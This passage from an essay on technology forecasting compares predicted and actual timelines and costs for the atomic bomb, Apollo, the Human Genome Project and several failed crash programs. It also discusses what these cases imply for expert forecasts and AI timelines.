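Much of this pessimism depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, which many physicists assumed would be tons. In the letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed for President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, they suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat.

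In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, recalculated how much uranium a bomb would need and found that a tiny fraction of the earlier estimate would be enough. They thought industry could separate the uranium-235 at a cost "certainly not prohibitive", and they urged Britain to start at once in case Germany had had the same idea. A 1994 note on the memorandum puts their estimate about 30 times too low. Their conclusion still held because the correct amount was kilograms, not tons.

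According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the memorandum reached Tizard, who asked the physicist George Thomson to form a committee, later code-named MAUD. In its summer report, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, from a plant costing about £5 million, barring major unforeseen difficulties.

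American scientists were more cautious. In May 1941, Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, advised the National Academy of Sciences in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". He also gave better than even odds of achieving a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, perhaps within 18 months. Fermi's team achieved one on December 2, 1942, almost exactly on that schedule. Unusually for a forecaster, Compton stated the level of effort he assumed, "normal, high pressure development". He added that luck might shorten the times but that later dates were more likely.

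A draft of the British report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, in July 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*. In November, another report from Compton's committee estimated that bombs could be available in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944. In December 1942, the officials overseeing the project gave Roosevelt a range of dates with rough odds. By the end of 1944, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, expected the first bomb "about 1 August 1945", according to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*.

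| Forecast | Expected date of a bomb |
|---|---|
| Compton, May 1941 | Not before 1945 |
| MAUD Committee, summer 1941 | Material ready by the end of 1943 |
| Compton's committee, November 1941 | Late 1944 to late 1945, with every possible effort |
| Bush, March 1942 | 1944 |
| Overseeing officials, December 1942 | Small chance by June 1944; good chance in the first half of 1945 |
| Groves, end of 1944 | About August 1, 1945 |

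The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. Insiders' forecasts from 1941 onward were therefore off by about a year and a half at most. They were mostly too optimistic, as Kahneman and Tversky would have predicted. The British committee expected the work to take about two and a half years, and it took four, though the Americans did not begin a full effort until 1942. The committee was much further off on cost. Its £5 million estimate was worth about $20 million, while the American plant that used the same general method cost about $500 million. Differences in the plants' design and size cannot account for most of this 25-fold gap.

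Compton's May 1941 estimate was the most accurate of the early ones, but it gave the earliest date he thought likely, not his best guess. Measured against that estimate, the project finished sooner than an informed scientist would have expected from vigorous but otherwise normal development, though not decades sooner.

Outsiders had no way to make such estimates. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in mid-1940, so by 1945 the best public information was five years old. Most of the people who worked on the bomb didn't know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the project's purpose only when he became president in April 1945.

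### How the Manhattan Project saved time

In early 1940, the American military gave uranium research $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which the Army took over in 1942, eventually cost about $2 billion, or roughly $22 billion in 2008 prices according to the Congressional Research Service. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and used about 0.4 percent of the country's gross domestic product in its most expensive year. Bohr had been right that building a bomb would take a national effort, but that effort used far less than all of the country's resources.

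In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so the project's leaders funded several ways of separating uranium-235 at once, along with reactors to make plutonium, another element that could fuel a bomb. They cut back one separation method late that year, when it looked the least promising. The remaining separation methods worked better in combination, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had passed through more than one kind of plant. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

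The Manhattan Project's leaders started building factories before the research was finished. Work on the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, began within months of Fermi's first chain reaction, which had produced almost no power. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, crews were building an enormous uranium plant in 1943 while scientists were still trying to make a usable version of its most important component. If the scientists had failed, most of the plant would have been worthless.

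Officials also gave the project top priority for scarce materials, ahead of the rest of the war effort. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to use in electrical equipment.

Even with nearly unlimited funds, the project needed several years, because the plants had to run for months before they made enough material for one weapon. Groves had hoped to have a second type of bomb by late spring 1945, but wrote that scientific difficulties had ended that hope.

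### Did Germany's low forecast make itself true?

Germany began earlier than its rivals. On April 29, 1939, a week after a French team published its count of the neutrons released by fission, officials met in Berlin and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to fission.

Germany never expanded its nuclear research into a crash program. By early 1942, the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. In June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, discussed the subject with Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading physicist. In a memoir written decades later, Speer recalled physicists telling him that he could expect nothing for three or four years. He then gave up on building a bomb and supported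 smaller-scale work on a reactor. Speer's memoirs are not always reliable, but this account is consistent with how little Germany spent.

Compton's committee had also estimated three or four years in November 1941. The two governments received nearly the same forecast and made opposite decisions, partly because they disagreed about how long the war would last. Compton had written that the struggle might continue "for a decade or more", in which case a bomb in 1945 would be well worth having. German leaders wanted weapons they could use much sooner.

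The German forecast was partly self-fulfilling, since nobody could build a bomb without the factories that Speer declined to fund. But it would probably have been right even if he had funded them. The American effort took about three years from the summer of 1942. A German program that started in June 1942 and matched that pace would have produced a bomb in the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. Germany was also short of labor and raw materials, and its factories were under air attack, so its program would probably have been slower.

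Pessimism also nearly stopped the work in Britain, where, according to Badash and colleagues, uranium research was close to being abandoned before Frisch and Peierls revived it. The British committee's optimistic report helped persuade the Americans to act, even though it underestimated both the time and the cost. Badash and colleagues suggest that history might have been different if someone had predicted the final cost of $2 billion. If so, an accurate cost forecast could have discouraged the project and made the forecasts of the bomb's date wrong.

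### What the famous quotations prove

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this history that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to some of the scientists most closely involved. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the milder claim in *The Precipice* (2020) that eminent scientists' confident dismissal of a technology is a reason to doubt it, but not "to bet our lives against it". Both cite Rutherford and Fermi, as well as Wilbur Wright, who recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years.

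Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, largely agrees with their conclusions but disputes this evidence in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Ord writes that Szilard had his idea the morning after Rutherford's speech, which makes the speech look very badly timed. Aird points out that the speech prompted the idea, so the timing was no coincidence, and that historians disagree about the exact date. Fermi's ten percent may have been a sound estimate, even though the event then happened. Wright may have made his remark out of frustration, or the story may have been embellished over time.

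Aird's most important objection is to how these cases were chosen. They were selected on the outcome, as when an author studies only successes, except that here the outcome was a mistaken forecast. Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts about new technologies and only 1 percent were badly wrong. An author looking for bad forecasts could still find ten. An author could therefore find four striking failures almost as easily if experts were nearly always right as if they were nearly always wrong.

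One reader of Aird's article argued that if a dismissal can provoke the discovery it rules out, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky claim. Another noted that the phrase "remote possibility" misleads listeners even if the speaker privately means ten percent. The same reader added that Fermi must have lacked most of the relevant information, because four years before running a reactor he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible.

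Aird is right that these quotations cannot show how often experts are wrong. They are also poor evidence against base rates, which almost nobody was using. But they show that a leading expert can be unaware of the decisive fact only a few years before a technology arrives, and that not knowing a method is weak evidence that one is far off.

Yudkowsky's five-year claim fits the reactor better than the bomb. In December 1937, five years before Fermi's reactor ran, nobody knew of a reaction that would work, and Bohr thought the goal was getting further away. In July 1940, five years before the first bomb test, Frisch and Peierls had already written their memorandum, and a British committee was studying it. Many other scientists still thought a bomb was remote, but the information needed to correct them existed. For the general public, the claim holds until Hiroshima, largely because of secrecy.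 Aird doubts that the same would apply to artificial intelligence, which companies were developing far more openly in 2020 than governments had developed the bomb.

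## Did Apollo and the Human Genome Project beat their forecasts?

Government agencies published dated plans for both the Moon landing and the human genome sequence, so there is less need to rely on remembered conversations than with the atomic bomb. Both finished before the date in an early official plan. But nobody had landed on the Moon or sequenced a human genome before, so the planners took the inside view instead of forecasting from base rates.

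### A Moon landing "Beyond 1970"

NASA drew up a long-range plan in December 1959, little more than a year after it began work. It expected to send an astronaut on a short flight into space in 1960, begin launches between 1965 and 1967 that would lead to a flight around the Moon, and send people to the Moon itself "Beyond 1970" (NASA, 1959).

Unlike most forecasters, NASA's planners stated the level of effort they were assuming, one suited to "an efficient and steadily growing capability". They wrote that more money would speed up progress, mainly by making it more certain that essential engineering work would finish on time, and that much less money would slow progress greatly. Their date was therefore conditional on a steady, unhurried program, and it left open how soon a landing could happen if the government decided to hurry.

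For a while, the government seemed unlikely to fund even a slower Apollo program. The historian John Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that in December 1960 a committee of President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that Apollo, then a plan for flights around the Moon and in Earth orbit, would cost $8 billion, and that a landing would cost another $26 billion to $38 billion. Eisenhower said he "was not about to hock his jewels" for it, and his last budget contained no money for Apollo.

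On April 12, 1961, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and President Kennedy asked for a contest in space that the United States could win. Ten days after the flight, NASA said a first Moon landing attempt might be possible in 1967 "with an accelerated U.S. effort". On May 25, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. Congress quickly agreed, and NASA's budget rose 89 percent in a year.

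Kennedy could have announced 1967 as the deadline for the Moon landing, but James Webb, NASA's administrator, advised against it because the agency had trouble meeting its target dates. The short flight planned for 1960, for example, did not take place until May 1961. Setting the deadline at the end of the decade gave NASA two more years. Webb used the agency's own record to correct an inside view, and the correction was about right. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

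| Forecast | First landing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, April 1958 | By the end of 1965 | $1.5 billion |
| Army, 1959 | Spring 1965 | $6 billion, including a lunar base |
| NASA, December 1959 | Beyond 1970 | None given for the landing |
| Eisenhower's advisers, December 1960 | None given | $34–46 billion |
| NASA working group, February 1961 | 1968–1971 | $7 billion |
| NASA, April 1961 | First attempt in 1967 | $33.7 billion for all of NASA's plans through 1970 |
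| NASA internal review, September 1963 | First attempt in late 1971 | $24 billion up to that attempt |
| Outcome | July 1969 | $25.8 billion through 1973 |

Apollo beat the 1959 plan by at least 17 months but missed NASA's first target by about two years. The two dates assumed different levels of effort, so the 1959 planners may well have been right about what their kind of program could do. To predict a landing in 1969, they would have had to foresee Gagarin's flight and Kennedy's response to it. Logsdon says there was no sign in January 1961 that Kennedy would make such a decision within four months.

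The most optimistic forecasts came from the armed services, which were competing for a leading role in space. *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, Logsdon's chapter in a 1970 book on Kennedy's decision, describes an Army plan for a 12-person Moon base by the end of 1966. The plan required 149 Saturn rocket launches, at more than five a month. Ten years later, five launches a year was above normal. Logsdon suggests that the services' need to sell their plans may explain the unrealistic dates and costs, much as Flyvbjerg would expect of promoters competing for public money. NASA's own committees were slower and less enthusiastic, and their forecasts were much more accurate.

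### What NASA already had in 1961

Measuring how long Apollo took from Kennedy's speech is misleading because work on its rockets had already begun. In April 1957, Wernher von Braun's engineers, many of whom had built the V-2 missile for Germany, began studying a very large rocket for the US Army. They planned to cluster existing engines to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, about four times as much as the Atlas missile. The Defense Department approved the work in August 1958, and the team and its rocket, by then called Saturn, later moved to NASA. Work had also begun on the F-1, a single engine as powerful as the cluster.

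By mid-1959 NASA had chosen a Moon landing as its long-term goal for human spaceflight, and by 1960 it had settled the basic design of a three-person spacecraft. Engineers at the military services and their contractors had spent years studying lunar missions. Their schedules were poor, but they had found no technical reason the trip would be impossible.

The most useful finding came from a working group led by George Low of NASA's human spaceflight office, which reported in February 1961 that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for a safe Moon landing. The atomic bomb had still required a breakthrough until at least 1939. NASA knew what it had to build, though it had to be much larger and more reliable than anything that existed.

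The Soviet lead was also smaller than it looked. Von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson in April 1961 that a Moon landing required rockets about ten times as capable as the Soviet Union's, so both countries would have to develop new ones. He thought the United States had an excellent chance of getting there first, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone.

### How Apollo saved time

When NASA suggested 1967, it had not decided how to reach the Moon. Most of its early planning assumed that one enormous rocket, the Nova, would send a complete spacecraft straight to the surface. Nova's first stage would need eight F-1 engines, and the spacecraft would have to land with all the fuel and equipment for the trip home, then lift off with them. An alternative was to launch the parts on two or three smaller rockets and join them in Earth orbit.

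John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued for a third method, called lunar orbit rendezvous. The astronauts would fly to the Moon in one spacecraft and leave it in lunar orbit with the fuel for the return journey. A small lander would take some of them to the surface and back to the spacecraft, and they would then abandon the lander. Because the main spacecraft and the return fuel stayed in orbit, a single Saturn V could launch everything. The drawback was that the astronauts would have to find and join another spacecraft a quarter of a million miles from help, in craft that could carry little extra weight.

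In November 1961, Houbolt went over several managers' heads with a nine-page letter in which he admitted that its reader might suspect "a crank". NASA's managers at first considered disciplining him. By June 1962, von Braun had changed his mind and supported the idea, saying it offered the best chance of success within the decade. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought it was a terrible mistake and delayed the final decision until November. Choosing a route took 18 months, nearly a fifth of the time between the speech and the deadline.

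Still, the expected landing date slipped by about four years in the two and a half years to September 1963. That month, two experienced NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, reviewed the program for its new head, George Mueller. They concluded that NASA probably couldn't land anyone on the moon within the decade at an acceptable risk, and that a first attempt was likely in late 1971.

Mueller responded by changing how NASA tested its rockets. Von Braun's team was used to proving one part of a rocket in flight before trusting the next. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top. This would save several launches if the rocket worked, but a failure could destroy all the hardware at once and leave engineers unsure of the cause. The vaccine makers took a similar risk in 2020 when they overlapped their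 trial phases.

Von Braun's staff were "incredulous", according to Logsdon, but could not find a convincing objection. Von Braun later said that without all-up testing the landing could not have happened as early as 1969. He said this after the gamble had succeeded, but it carries some weight because he led the team that had doubted the idea. The 1963 forecast failed partly because it helped persuade Mueller to abandon the schedule it described.

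### What the money bought

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Annual spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo took about 0.4 percent of U.S. gross domestic product that year, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

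Low's group correctly forecast a Moon landing between 1968 and 1971, but the program cost almost four times the $7 billion the group had estimated. The British committee on the atomic bomb also predicted the timing much more accurately than the cost. When a government holds to a date and pays to fix whatever problems turn up, mistakes in the plan should lead to extra spending instead of delay. In such programs, costs are probably a better test of the planners' foresight than dates.

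In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who then ran Apollo, asked for another $400 million, and Kennedy asked Webb whether a landing in 1966 was possible. Webb replied that the existing target of late 1967 involved "a vigorous and driving effort, but does not represent a crash program". He said a 1966 attempt would need one, with large and immediate budget increases and high risk. Kennedy kept the existing plan. Webb was using "crash program" more strictly than most people do. Apollo had the government's highest priority for scarce resources and was a crash program in the ordinary sense, but its leaders chose not to spend more to try to land a year earlier.

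Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, gives a rough idea of what happens with less money. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing and that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its own. Apollo's first landing came a little over eight years after Kennedy's speech. By March 2026, Artemis had run for about as long, counting from the 2017 presidential directive, without landing anyone. This is only weak evidence, because the programs differ in many ways and Artemis's planners already know that a landing is possible, but it fits what NASA's planners wrote in 1959 about money and the rate of progress.

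### The plan to sequence the genome

A person's DNA contains about three billion chemical letters, called bases, and sequencing means reading them in order. In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US Department of Energy planned to spend about $200 million a year on the Human Genome Project for roughly 15 years, or $3 billion in all. The project began in October 1990, so it was due to finish in 2005.

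The Human Genome Project's planners expected sequencing to start slowly and speed up later. According to the Energy Department's *Human Genome Research*, the technology of the time could have sequenced the genome, but too slowly and at too high a cost, so the early years went largely into making the methods 10 to 20 times as efficient. In the first five years, a third of the planned time, the laboratories were to map the chromosomes, bring the cost of sequencing down to 50 cents a base, and sequence just 10 million bases of human DNA, a third of one percent of the genome. If they had met this target exactly, a straight-line projection would have put the finish 1,500 years after the start.

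JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the Human Genome Project seven years in (JASON 1997). Laboratories had by then placed about 80 million bases of reasonably long human sequence in public databases, half of them in the previous six months, and 97.3 percent of the genome was left to do. To finish on time, the laboratories would have to average 400 million bases a year, but the world's large sequencing centers could manage only about 100 million, and some of that capacity went to other species. JASON found this "sobering" and reported that most observers thought the project needed significant advances in technology.

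### Celera and the race to a draft

On May 8, 1998, news spread that Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, had found private backing for a company that would sequence the human genome in three years. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls the leaders of the public project gathering four days later in "various stages of shock, anger and despair". The company, soon named Celera, planned to break up the whole genome at random, sequence the fragments, and use computers to reassemble them. The public laboratories first established where each large piece of DNA belonged and then sequenced it in smaller pieces, which took more preparation but made reassembly easier.

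That October, the leaders of the public project moved their finishing date from 2005 to the end of 2003 and planned a "working draft" by the end of 2001. They had finished only about 6 percent of the genome. Five months later, they moved the draft's due date up to the spring of 2000. *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, a statement from NHGRI, the NIH institute in charge, reports that the project had sequenced 480 million bases by March 1999, 260 million of them to the finished standard of at most one error in 10,000. The cost had fallen to between 20 and 30 cents a base.

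To cover 90 percent of the genome by spring, the laboratories had to produce more than four times as much sequence in one year as in all previous years combined. They nearly did. Smaglik's *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* reported that the public and private projects had each passed a billion bases before the spring deadline, and the two announced their drafts together on June 26, 2000. According to Walgate's *Public or private?*, the public project had by that day sequenced 87 percent of the genome but finished only 24 percent. In *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, some geneticists told Science News that the announcement was more public relations than a true end to the work. Part of the speed came from celebrating an earlier, less demanding milestone, as with the emergency authorization of vaccines.

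According to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main public sequencing centers, attributed the acceleration to the laboratories' new and better machines and to Celera's announcement of its plans. It is hard to say how much each contributed. The public project was already revising its goals when Celera appeared, and it could not have sequenced two billion bases in 15 months without machines able to do it, however strong the rivalry. But the second change of date, from the end of 2001 to the spring of 2000, came so soon after the first that competition probably had a lot to do with it.

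Press reports often compared the public project's $3 billion with Celera's $200 million, as The Washington Times (2000) did. This comparison makes Celera look more efficient than it was, because the $3 billion covered 15 years of work, including maps, the genomes of other species and the development of better methods. Celera could also use the public data, which the public project's laboratories released within a day.

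The public project announced its completion in April 2003, about two years early and, according to The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome*, under budget. According to NHGRI (2003), the finished sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, and it was 99.99 percent accurate. In its *Overview* of the project, the Department of Energy attributes the early finish to rapid technological advances.

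The Human Genome Project had a 15-year schedule and a steady budget close to what its planners had requested. It was not much of a crash program until 1998, when it became urgent, and even then it beat the official plan by a modest margin. It is a better example of a forecast that relied on technological improvements the planners expected and funded than of one overturned by a sudden increase in funding.

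### Straight lines and doublings

The Human Genome Project's reputation as a failure of forecasting comes mostly from people who weren't involved in planning it. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describing biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and so expected the whole to take a century or longer. Kurzweil names none of them in the passage. The arithmetic is also odd, since at that rate the work would take 10,000 years. Anyone who predicted a century was already assuming that the average pace would be 100 times faster, which was too pessimistic but far from a straight-line extrapolation.

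JASON's figures allow a fairer test because they come from near the project's halfway point and were not chosen with the answer in mind. In November 1997, the laboratories had produced 80 million of the 3,000 million bases. If they had produced all of these since October 1990, their average was about 11 million a year, and a straight-line forecast would give another 260 years for the remaining 2,920 million. A more careful forecaster would have used only the latest six months, when the laboratories produced 40 million bases. At that rate, 80 million a year, the remainder would take 36.5 years.

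The alternative is to assume that the total keeps doubling at regular intervals. The number of doublings needed was

log₂(3,000 ÷ 80) ≈ 5.2,

and the time remaining is 5.2 multiplied by the doubling time.

| Assumption from November 1997 | Forecast finish |
|---|---|
| Straight line, average pace since 1990 | About 2258 |
| Straight line, pace of the latest six months | 2034 |
| Doubling every 18 months | Late 2005 |
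| Doubling every 12 months | Early 2003 |
| Doubling every 6 months | Mid-2000 |
| Actual completion | April 2003 |

All three doubling forecasts come within three years of the real date, while the better of the two straight-line forecasts is off by three decades. A year later, Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* reported that the project had sequenced some 7 percent of the genome after eight years. A straight-line forecast from that average pace would have left more than a century of work.

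The straight-line projection failed because the amount of DNA sequenced in the early years was a poor measure of progress. Laboratories had spent those years on maps and methods, as planned. Kahneman's textbook team could not have expected a similar speed-up, because nobody was developing technology that would let them write chapters ten times as fast.

Nobody in 1997 had a good reason to pick the 12-month doubling time that gives early 2003 in the table. The only doubling JASON could observe had taken six months, and a forecaster who trusted it would have expected the finished sequence almost three years too early. JASON put capacity at about 50 million bases a year for 1998 and calculated that it would have to double every 18 months to meet the 2005 deadline. The Energy Department's new sequencing center planned a similar pace, growing from 57 million bases a year in 1998 to 250 million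 in 2001, which is a doubling about every 17 months. With 5.2 doublings to go, each extra month in the doubling time delays the finish by about five months, so a reasonable forecast in 1997 would have been a range from 2000 to 2005.

The doubling time did not stay constant either. From November 1997 to June 2000, the finished sequence grew from 2.7 to 24 percent of the genome, doubling about every ten months. From then until April 2003, the doubling time was about a year and a half. The laboratories had turned to closing gaps and correcting errors, which they could not automate as easily as the first reading. The average doubling time over the whole period happened to be close to a year.

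Kurzweil presents the genome alongside computer chess as evidence that people underestimate steady doubling, and many AI forecasters now extrapolate trends in the same way. Both examples are selected on the outcome, since each trend continued until it reached its goal. A forecaster in 1997 had better reasons than the shape of the curve to expect growth in sequencing. The machines were improving, the cost per base was falling, and the agencies had already budgeted for larger laboratories. Sequencing output also had to double only five more times.

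The yearly doubling eventually stopped. The sequence announced in 2003 left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly long stretches of repeated patterns. Machines at the time read fewer than a thousand bases at once, which produced thousands of nearly identical fragments that computers could not put in order. If the total had kept doubling every year, the last 8 percent would have taken about six weeks. Researchers finished it in 2022, using machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

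## How often do crash programs fail?

The COVID-19 vaccines, the atomic bomb, Apollo and the genome sequence show that concentrated efforts can succeed, but not how often they do. The success rate depends on how many comparable programs have been attempted. If these four are the only successes, the rate is 40 percent if there were ten attempts and 10 percent if there were forty. There is no agreed list of attempts, so either figure could be right.

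The four programs are famous because they worked, so the sample is selected on the outcome. Studying them more closely doesn't show how many other programs there were. Even a complete list would leave the success rate uncertain if it were short. If four out of a fair sample of ten programs succeeded, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

### Eight programs that failed or ran late

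John McGowan, a physicist by training, calls the Manhattan Project a fluke in a 2011 essay for Math Blog. He says many later programs failed to repeat its success, including the war on cancer and fusion power. The table lists six more.

| Program | Promise | Spending | Result | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War on cancer, US, from 1971 | Conquer cancer by 1976 | Federal cancer research budget tripled in five years | No general cure; death rate rose until 1991 | Missing science |
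| HIV vaccine, from 1984 | A vaccine ready for testing in about two years | Roughly $800 million a year worldwide in the 2010s | No working vaccine | Missing science |
| Fusion power, US, from 1980 | A demonstration plant around 2000 | Far less than the planned $20 billion | No plant by 2000 | Too little money, missing science |
| Soviet Moon landing, 1964–1974 | A landing by 1968 | Roughly 4 billion rubles | Four failed launches | Late start, too little money, rival designers |
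| Nuclear-powered aircraft, US, 1946–1961 | A test flight in 1956–57 | $1.04 billion | No nuclear-powered flight | Moving goal, divided management |
| Human Brain Project, Europe, 2013–2023 | A simulated human brain within a decade | €607 million | No full simulation, but useful maps and tools | Vague goal, divided management |
| Fifth Generation computers, Japan, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason and converse | Roughly $400 million | Working prototypes that few companies wanted | Missing science, a changing market |
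| Missile defense, US, 1983–1993 | Make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" | Roughly $30 billion | No shield | Missing science, moving goal |

President Richard Nixon launched the war on cancer by calling for the kind of concentrated effort that had "split the atom and took man to the moon". But physicists understood fission before the Manhattan Project began, and NASA's engineers believed they could reach the Moon without a breakthrough. Cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what makes a normal cell cancerous. It was not until 1976 that a team in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal gene in healthy cells. The extra money paid for much useful research, and the American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because people smoke less, but this progress came decades after the date Congress had named.

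In 1984, US health secretary Margaret Heckler said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There's a Vaccine?* (2020). American researchers began testing a candidate in people in 1987, so her estimate for testing was off by only about a year. The larger mistake was to assume that a vaccine ready for testing would soon become one that worked. There was still no working vaccine in 2020, and another large trial stopped early in 2023 because the vaccine was not preventing infections.

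Forecasts of fusion power depended on funding that Congress never provided. A 1980 law called for a demonstration power plant around the turn of the century, with expected spending of about $20 billion over 20 years. Actual funding never came close to that, and the annual budget fell after the mid-1980s. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about what a fully funded program would have done. But physicists also still had hard problems to solve in confining the hot gas, and more money might not have solved them by 2000.

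The Soviet Union committed itself to a Moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and spent much less than the United States. Two of its leading rocket designers, Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, quarreled over which fuel to use, so Korolev turned to an aircraft engine company for the rocket's engines. To save time and money, the engineers launched the whole N1 rocket without ever firing its complete first stage on the ground. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. NASA also flew all the Saturn V's stages together on the first launch, but only after firing each stage on the ground. Someone who studied only Apollo could easily conclude that skipping test flights is a safe way to save years.

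### A program with eight goals

The nuclear-powered aircraft is the best documented of these failures, because federal auditors at the GAO reviewed it in 1963. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could reach any target in the world from bases deep inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for the reactor.

In April 1952 the Air Force proposed a test flight for 1956 or 1957. A year later, the National Security Council decided that the country did not need the program, and the Air Force canceled work on the test aircraft. That December, the Air Force told the AEC that an intercontinental bomber had the highest priority and that a nuclear one might be ready by 1960. The GAO counts eight successive goals between April 1952 and the program's end in March 1961, an average of one every 13 months. They ranged from basic research to a complete weapon.

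Each change of goal wasted some of the work done for the previous one. The program spent about $17 million on facilities it barely or never used, including an $8 million site for testing the aircraft's engines that was used only for storage. The AEC once waited more than two years for the Defense Department to make a major decision. Each agency also signed its own contracts with the same two engine companies.

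The Defense Department's head of research gave another explanation in July 1959. He complained that the program had looked for "short cuts to early flight" and had spent most of its money on whatever could fly soonest and on testing how tires, oils and electronics stood up to radiation, with only a small fraction going to develop a better reactor. After 13 years, he thought, the program was still at least four years from flying a plane that "can just barely fly". If he was right, the hurry did harm, because the managers were paying to speed up the easy parts while the hardest part delayed the whole program.

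### Failures that produced something useful

The Human Brain Project is harder to judge. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from Nature, reports that the founder, Henry Markram, said the project would simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. In 2014, Markram and two other leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the board replaced the three leaders the next year. The project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and ended in 2023 without producing the simulation.

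It did produce detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a set of research tools called EBRAINS. It also led to a trial that tested whether computer models of 356 patients' own brains could improve their epilepsy surgery. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says a panel of scientists working for the European Commission judged the project's ten years very positively. EBRAINS has an obvious interest in that verdict, but the panel may well be right, since a project can miss its stated goal and still be worth the money. If a forecaster was asked in 2013 whether the project would simulate a brain by 2023, the correct answer was still no.

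Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If promoters often have to promise too much to get funding, many programs that fail by their own standard were bound to do so.

Japan's Fifth Generation project has a similarly mixed record. Its researchers built parallel computers that performed logical reasoning quickly, but by the time they finished, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialized ones. Computers did become able to hold conversations, but about 30 years later and by a different method.

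President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program is a clearer failure. In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. In 1991, the government gave up on stopping a full Soviet attack and aimed instead to stop a small one.

The causes in the table deserve some suspicion. Andy Prince and Christian Smart, who analyze NASA's costs, warn in *Being Certain About Uncertainty* that people build tidy stories about the past and then mistake them for an understanding of it. Apollo's managers also quarreled, and the Manhattan Project's leaders changed their minds about which methods to favor. If the projects had failed, historians would probably blame those quarrels and changes.

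The eight programs cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either, because they were chosen for having failed or run late. Adding them to the four famous successes gives a success rate of four in twelve, or 33 percent, but that number is meaningless for the same reason. Several of the eight were also not crash programs in the full sense. American fusion research had a steady or shrinking budget for most of its history, and the Human Brain Project released its money in phases to laboratories that competed for it.

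### The record of large projects

Much better data exist on large projects in general. Flyvbjerg has assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In that database, nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the benefits their planners promised, according to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done*.

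By subtraction, about 40 percent of big projects stay within budget but finish late. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, by contrast, came much closer to their planned dates than to their planned costs.

The largest projects do worse on cost. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten go over budget and that the record has not improved in 70 years. Overruns vary by project type. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) found that in a set of 2,062 projects, dams cost 1.96 times their estimate on average, railways 1.40 times and roads 1.24 times. The railways also delivered only two-thirds of their expected benefits.

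These results are more uneven than the averages show. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites a study of 245 large dams in which the average overrun was 96 percent but the median was only 27 percent, largely because a few projects had extreme overruns.

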